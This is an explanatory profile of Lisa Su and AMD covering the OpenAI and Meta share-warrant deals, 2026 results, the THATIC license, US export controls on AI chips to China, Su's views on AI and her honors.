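Su's strategy is to make AMD the center of an open alternative to Nvidia. "Nobody wants to be locked into a proprietary ecosystem," she told TIME. Meta was already buying AMD's chips and contributing to its code. AMD also backed two industry standards for connecting AI chips from different makers, Ultra Accelerator Link and Ultra Ethernet, and Intel joined both. Openness suits a company in second place, but customers also have a reason to support it. Patrick Moorhead, an analyst and former AMD executive, told TIME that without AMD, Nvidia could double its prices.

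She also argues that no single chip will suit every task. She told Stratechery that algorithms were changing too quickly in 2024 for much specialization, but that once they settled, customers would save money and power by tailoring hardware to their workloads. She expected big GPUs to stay at the center for a while, with CPUs handling many smaller models.

The interviewer reasonably objected that in a young market, customers may prefer one company's tightly integrated product, and open, modular systems may not be good enough yet. Su replied that she was looking five years ahead. But AMD has moved some way toward the integrated model. In March 2025 it completed a $4.4 billion purchase of ZT Systems, which designed and built equipment for large data centers. It kept the designers and sold the factories that October. The result is Helios, a complete rack that combines MI455X GPUs, EPYC CPUs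 and AMD's own networking. Helios follows a rack specification from Meta, so AMD can still call it open, but customers now buy much more of the system from AMD.

Large technology companies are also designing their own AI chips, which could reduce AMD's sales. Su told TIME she saw this as an opportunity, since no customer would want to match the $6 billion a year AMD was then spending on research and development. In the first half of 2026, AMD spent $4.9 billion on it. Her optimism has some support so far in CPU sales, because even a custom AI chip needs a CPU to manage it, and OpenAI chose AMD's EPYC CPUs for its first custom chips. AMD has also agreed to buy Taalas, which makes specialized inference chips. The deal fits Su's view that GPUs won't do everything.

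### Shares for OpenAI and Meta

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to a plan to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD's Instinct GPUs over several years. Companies measure orders this large by the electricity the equipment will use, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The Decoder reported that this would be OpenAI's first large-scale use of AMD hardware. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), only the first gigawatt, of MI450-series chips, is a binding commitment.

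AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the right to them in stages, beginning with delivery of the first gigawatt of chips and ending when it has bought all six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, up to $600, and OpenAI has to meet technical and commercial conditions before it can claim the shares it has earned. It loses the right to any shares whose conditions have not been met by October 5, 2030.

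Meta signed a very similar agreement in February 2026, also for 6 gigawatts and up to 160 million shares at one cent each. A copy of the filing at Boardroom Alpha gives the same final price target of $600 and an expiry date in February 2031.

At $600 a share, 160 million shares are worth $96 billion, and OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for them. It can also give up part of the warrant instead of paying cash. It then receives Y(A − B)/A shares, where Y is the number it claims, A is the market price and B is the one-cent exercise price. At $600, OpenAI would give up about 2,667 of its 160 million shares.

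AMD's share price has already passed $600. AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 1.632 billion shares in July 2026, so the $1 trillion valuation the company reached in September works out to about $613 a share. That did not release the final warrant shares, because AMD had only just begun delivering the chips. The price has since fallen, closing at $466.84 on November 2, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). In late November, Scott (2026) valued each warrant at about $72.6 billion, or $454 a share, which would make AMD worth about $740 billion.

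If both customers claimed all the shares under their warrants, they would together own 320 million of about 1.95 billion shares, or roughly a sixth of AMD, and each would hold about 8%. News reports often describe each warrant as a 10% stake because they compare it with AMD's existing shares only.

Critics call deals like these circular because a supplier gives its customer something valuable, which the customer uses to buy the supplier's products, making demand look higher than it is. The terms allow for this, since OpenAI may sell its AMD shares, with some restrictions, and could spend the proceeds on AMD's chips. The discount could also be very large. Fortune (2026) put the value of Meta's agreement at up to $100 billion, and if AMD's shares reached $600, Meta's warrant would give it back $96 billion of that.

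But Meta would receive that much only if AMD's other shareholders also did very well. AMD was worth $267 billion just before the OpenAI agreement, according to RTÉ, or about $165 a share. A rise to $600 would add about $700 billion to the value of the existing shares, even though their owners would hold a smaller part of the company. Neither customer can collect the full amount by placing orders unless AMD's share price also rises.

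ABI Research defended the agreements differently, arguing that Nvidia had taken a stake in its customer in its circular deals, whereas AMD's customers could take a stake in AMD. That gives OpenAI and Meta a reason to help improve AMD's software, and some influence over its future chips. The distinction has since become less clear because AMD now invests in its customers too. It bought $1 billion of Meta's shares in October 2026 and has committed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic (Wheatley, 2026, *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*). By June it had also guaranteed data-center leases for some of its partners, with exposure of up to $4.1 billion. If spending on AI fell sharply, AMD could lose orders and money on its investments while also having to pay out on its guarantees.

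The agreements support AMD's plans less strongly than ordinary orders of the same size would. They still show that two of the most demanding buyers of AI chips consider AMD's hardware usable, since even a large discount is worth little if the chips can't run their models. Microsoft and Oracle are better evidence of demand at normal prices because both are running Helios racks without holding one of these warrants.

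The warrants already affect AMD's reported profits. In the third quarter of 2026, as deliveries under the agreements began, AMD recorded a charge of $1.097 billion for a change in their value. International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026) put the charge at 66 cents per share. AMD treats the warrants as a liability, which generally grows when its share price rises, so a higher share price can reduce reported profit. Colliander's *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (2026) pointed out that the charge used no cash. AMD leaves it out of its adjusted earnings, which makes quarters easier to compare, but existing shareholders will still bear the cost of the warrants if AMD issues the new shares.

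### Results in 2026

AMD's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 45% higher than a year earlier, almost entirely because of data centers. The figures below come from AMD's results and Blackwood (2026), *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Data-center revenue ($ billion) | Data centers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 9.2 | 4.3 | 47% |
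| Q4 2025 | 10.3 | 5.4 | 52% |
| Q1 2026 | 10.3 | 5.8 | 56% |
| Q2 2026 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| Q3 2026 | 13.4 | 8.5 | 64% |

AMD's net profit in the third quarter of 2026 was $2.4 billion, or $3.5 billion on its adjusted measure. Gaming revenue fell 40% from a year earlier to $773 million, mainly because current consoles are late in their life cycle. Gaming, which helped keep AMD going in 2015, now brings in about 6% of the company's revenue.

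AMD began shipping the MI455X in volume during the quarter. Kovar (2026) reports in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first Helios racks running by early November. Su described the racks' early performance as very strong.

GPUs account for only part of the growth. Sales of EPYC server processors more than doubled over the year, partly because AI agents rely on CPUs to run software and use other programs. AMD expected its AI business to overtake server CPUs in the fourth quarter, so AI chips must still have brought in less than half of the $8.5 billion in the third quarter.

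Nvidia remains far larger. Its data-center revenue was $51.2 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, about twelve times AMD's at the time. AMD's data-center revenue has nearly doubled since, but its record quarter in 2026 was only a sixth of what Nvidia had sold a year earlier.

AMD forecast about $17 billion of revenue for the fourth quarter of 2026 and growth of more than 80% in 2027. Much of that growth depends on customers installing roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD equipment in 2027, as they plan to do, and they will need land, electricity and financing for it. When an analyst asked whether customers would get all three, Su said AMD had planned the expansion with them and knew which data centers the GPUs were going to.

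## What are her public views and roles, and what has she been honored for?

Su's most disputed decision as chief executive was to license some of AMD's x86 designs in 2016, when the company was still losing money. A group of state-backed Chinese companies paid for the right to use the designs in processors for the Chinese market. AMD set up two joint ventures for this with Higon Information Technology, a Chinese company known as THATIC. AMD received $293 million and a share in both ventures, which it still held in May 2026.

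### The license to THATIC

Pentagon officials tried and failed to block the deal, according to a Wall Street Journal report that TIME summarizes. The Journal cited worries that AMD had handed over know-how that could help China's military and chip industry. AMD denied trying to avoid scrutiny and said the story contained "several factual errors and omissions". It said it had correctly briefed the Pentagon and other agencies and received no objections. Both accounts could be partly true if officials objected within the government but never told AMD.

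In June 2019 the Commerce Department added THATIC and the joint ventures to its Entity List, which names foreign organizations it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. American companies need a license to export controlled technology to anyone on the list. The department could stop new deliveries but could not take back designs the Chinese engineers already had, which makes licensing a design a more serious step than selling finished chips.

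"It was a very different era," Su told TIME. She has a point about the law. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) says that before 2018, American policy let companies throughout the chip industry sell a wide range of products and services in China. But it adds that this trade helped China build competitors, and that joint ventures with American companies contributed to some of China's advances. TIME concluded that the 2016 deal now looks like a misstep. The deal was probably legal and AMD badly needed the money, but the Pentagon's reported worry was reasonable even then.

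### Controls on AI chips and the 15% payment

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. At first a chipmaker could comply by slowing the connection between chips. Nvidia cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and kept selling. A year later the department ended this workaround by measuring each chip's total processing performance, which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip that scores 4,800 or more requires an export license.

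AMD's MI300X, rated at 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, scores about 20,900 (1,307 × 16), more than four times the limit. The chip is rated about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but its score stays the same because each operation counts half as much. The department also looks at performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, to keep companies from getting around the limit by selling more small, fast chips. The rules also cover Chinese companies' data centers in other countries.

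AMD designed a weaker GPU, the MI308, for the Chinese market. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that in April 2025 the Trump administration barred shipments of such chips without a license, then reversed course in July. AMD had already built up stock for Chinese customers, and it recorded $800 million of inventory and related charges in the second quarter. According to its results, AMD sold no MI308s to China in the third quarter and about $390 million worth in the fourth, when it also reversed about $360 million of the charges, leaving a net charge of roughly $440 million for the year.

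The government approved the sales in August 2025 on terms that would give it 15% of the proceeds, or about $58 million on the fourth quarter's sales. The arrangement was less settled than news reports of an "agreement" suggested. In its quarterly filing of May 2026, AMD wrote only that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving the money, and that the government had published no regulation requiring payment.

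Such a payment may also be illegal. The Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and a separate law bars the Commerce Department from charging fees for considering or issuing export licenses. The Congressional Research Service raised both points but decided neither, because much depends on how the government collects the money and whether companies pay voluntarily. AMD warned investors that a demand for a share of revenue could lead to lawsuits and help competitors that do not have to pay.

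Former US officials objected that the government should not trade national security decisions for revenue, and noted that it had previously refused China's attempts to bargain over export controls. Their objection is hard to answer, because a 15% payment does not make the MI308 any safer if the chip would help China's military, and if it would not, the government has little reason to restrict it. People who favor wider sales argue that they keep American companies competitive and may keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology. Those are reasons to allow the sales, but they do little to justify the payment.

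### What AMD can sell in China in late 2026

In January 2026 the administration went further and allowed conditional sales of stronger chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) lists some of the conditions. The Chinese buyer must have procedures for complying with export rules, including screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

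AMD received licenses for its MI325 under these tighter terms in February. The chips must enter the United States for testing, where they incur a 25% tariff before going on to China. The government therefore collects a higher percentage than it had wanted on the MI308, and it does so through an import tax, which the Constitution allows.

Congress has been more skeptical than the administration. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block exports of AI chips to adversaries, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). The administration argued in its defense that the chips on offer are generations behind the newest ones, as Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported.

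In November 2026 the same committee released the government's licensing records. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists Tencent, with 150,000 chips, and Alibaba, with 75,000, as the largest named buyers. Both are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD. The Pentagon added some buyers to that list only after their licenses were approved, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

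The total combines Nvidia's and AMD's chips, and it overstates the trade so far because the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). China also limits imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first H200s had reached ByteDance and Tencent by August, but that most of the chips licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland. Meanwhile, Chinese chipmakers had taken much of the market. In May, AMD did not know whether China would admit any MI325s.

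AMD's restricted AI chips have therefore brought in little revenue from China. The $390 million of MI308 sales in late 2025 made up just under 4% of that quarter's revenue, and AMD's forecast for the next quarter included only $100 million, according to Quiver Quantitative. Su had been cautious about these sales from the start, saying in November 2025 that the situation was fluid and that AMD was still working out how much demand there was, TrendForce reported.

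Ordinary chips matter far more to AMD's business in China than the MI308 does. China and Hong Kong provided 15% of its revenue in 2023, or $3.4 billion, and CFi.CN's *研报质疑AMD中国关联风险 AI芯片出口管制或收紧* (2026) put the share above 20% in December 2026. DIGITIMES's *AMD pivots to China developer ecosystems as Nvidia retreats* (2026) reports that AMD is now courting Chinese software developers and universities and promoting AI on PCs and other local devices. AMD has much more to lose from broader controls, or from Chinese retaliation, than from a ban on the MI308.

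AMD also faces accusations that restricted products reach China by other routes. Shilov (2026), in *Leading semiconductor analyst says AMD should be investigated for 'treason'*, reported one about radar chips from a product line AMD gained when it bought Xilinx. Someone had allegedly quoted a crowdfunding project $1,000 for a chip that costs $36,000. AMD blamed diversion, the illegal resale of chips by intermediaries. The price supports that explanation, since AMD would have no obvious reason to sell a scarce chip for 3% of its value. But it doesn't show how carefully AMD checks its distributors, and AMD warns in its own filing that it may be unable to control gray-market sales.

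The other accusation came from Hunterbrook, a news outlet with an affiliated fund that trades on its reporting. According to CFi.CN, Hunterbrook found that IEIT Systems, a server maker on the Entity List, was still getting AMD's latest firmware, the software that starts and controls a server's hardware. Companies linked to IEIT were selling AMD servers with very similar firmware, which Hunterbrook took as a sign of indirect supply. Similar firmware is weaker evidence than shipping records, and a license could make some of this trade legal. AMD had not clearly said whether it had a license.

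### "You have to run faster"

Su wants to sell as widely as the law allows. "We want to service the entire world with our chips," she told TIME in late 2024, adding that she wanted the United States to be the most advanced semiconductor country. On competition from China, she said, "You have to run faster." In *Lisa Su on AMD's Strategy for Growth and the Future of AI* (Javed, 2024), she accepted that governments need to protect national security. She said there was plenty of market elsewhere, but still counted China among AMD's important markets.

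AMD has a commercial interest in this position. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that Su has chaired, argues against export controls and spent more than $4.5 million on lobbying between 2022 and late 2024. Su said her own lobbying aims to make sure "that any desired policy has the desired effect". TIME pointed out that AMD has a reason to oppose wider controls even when officials think national security requires them.

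While AI chips were scarce, the interest was weaker than it looks. TIME found that the controls had done little damage to chipmakers' profits by late 2024, because other customers would buy whatever China could not. But AMD had made the MI308 specifically for China, and lost $440 million when that market closed.

Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, disagrees with selling so widely. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 that approving Nvidia's H200 chip was a "wrong path" that would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The same rule also applies to AMD.

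His objection exposes a gap in Su's argument. Running faster keeps American designs ahead, but success in AI also depends on how many good chips a country has. China struggles to make enough of them, and imports help make up the shortfall even when they are a generation or two old. The best reply is that export controls push Chinese customers toward domestic chips, and their spending funds the development of future rivals. This is probably partly true, but China adopted its policy of self-sufficiency in 2014, years before the controls, and restricted imports even after Washington had approved them. Freer sales probably would not have kept China dependent for long.

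### Her views on AI

In August 2024, Su told Javed that people who thought AI was a bubble were "completely wrong". She considers AI bigger than the PC, the internet, the mobile phone or the cloud, and said the critics were looking at returns over the next six months when they should be looking at five years. She argued that larger models work better but need more computing power, and that better models make people more productive, which justifies buying still more computing power.

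Part of that reasoning soon needed revision. By the end of 2024, some computer scientists were reporting diminishing returns from larger models, and companies had begun to improve results by letting models run longer on each question. This also takes many chips, so Su's forecast of demand still held. In late 2024 she predicted a market of $500 billion for specialized AI chips by 2028. In August 2026, on the earnings call transcribed in StatementDog's *超微半導體 (AMD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, she predicted a market of about $1.4 trillion for data-center AI accelerators by 2030, with growth of more than 45% a year. At 45% annual growth, that implies about $670 billion in 2028 ($1.4 trillion ÷ 1.45²), a third more than her earlier figure.

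She still spoke of "early innings" on that call. AMD's growth suggests she was right about demand, at least so far, but it doesn't rule out a bubble, because that depends on whether the companies buying the chips eventually earn enough from them. A technology can also be both early and overpriced, as the internet, one of Su's own comparisons, was in 2000. And Su runs a company that sells computing power, so her view that "everybody needs more compute" should carry somewhat less weight.

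Su spoke most fully about AI and people in her MIT commencement address of May 2026. She said AI differs from earlier waves of technology because it could speed up discovery in every field, and that we may learn more in the next ten years than in the last thirty. Medicine excites her most. No doctor can know all the world's medicine, and she hopes AI can bring the best of that knowledge to each patient. She had earlier been fairly cautious on this subject with Javed, saying AI could help researchers get closer to an answer on cancer.

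Su told the graduates that AI at its best "does not replace people" and "makes each of us more capable". She said it cannot decide which problems are worth solving, make hard judgment calls with imperfect information, or take responsibility for the outcome.

The claim about responsibility is the most convincing of these. Someone has to answer for a decision, and a company or hospital can't pass that on to a program, however good its advice. Choosing problems depends partly on values, so people have a reason to keep that job even if AI gets good at it. The claim about judgment is much weaker, because an AI agent that fixes a program has to choose between possible causes without knowing which is right, and AMD sells software that relies on agents doing this.

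Su's claim in her commencement address that AI does not replace people is a prediction about employers as well as a description of the technology. It does not follow from AI making workers more productive. If an engineer with AI can do in hours what used to take weeks, AMD might take on more projects or hire fewer engineers. Which happens depends on how much extra work there is to do, and Su did not address that.

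In its filings, AMD treats AI's risks mainly as business risks, telling investors that problems with the responsible use of AI could damage its reputation and lead to legal liability. Su testified before the Senate Commerce Committee with other technology executives in May 2025. Their first request was to remove regulation that they said held back their companies and sent business to China, according to a caption in Newsio's *AMD reports better-than-expected results but margin guidance only meets estimates* (2025). The caption describes the executives as a group, so Su's own position may have been narrower.

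### Advisory posts and honors

Su has served on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The council of scientists, engineers and executives advises the president and has no power over export licenses. Still, she has advised an administration that AMD was asking for permission to sell chips.

In 2021 she became the first woman to receive the Robert N. Noyce Medal from IEEE, a professional association for engineers. The medal recognized her leadership on semiconductor products and her business strategy. It is named after a founder of Intel and is separate from the Noyce Award that the Semiconductor Industry Association gave her in 2020.

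MIT named Building 12 after her in 2022, following her donation. She was the first alumna to give MIT a building that bears her name. The building houses MIT.nano, and researchers use its shared clean rooms for the kind of work she did as a student. In 2026 she received the National Medal of Science, the US government's highest award for contributions to science and engineering.

TIME named Su its CEO of the Year in 2024, chiefly for AMD's recovery. The company's shares had risen nearly fiftyfold in ten years, and Harvard Business School had begun teaching her leadership of AMD as a case study. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told the magazine that the recovery was "one of the great turnaround stories of modern American business history".

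The profile also included criticism. Besides the Chinese license, TIME stressed that AMD was a distant second to Nvidia and behind it in software. AMD also depended on factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, for most of its best chips. Su holds weekend meetings and likes to use morning calls to discuss the details of long documents sent out after midnight. Patrick Moorhead, an analyst and former AMD executive, said that people who miss their commitments struggle to last at the company.
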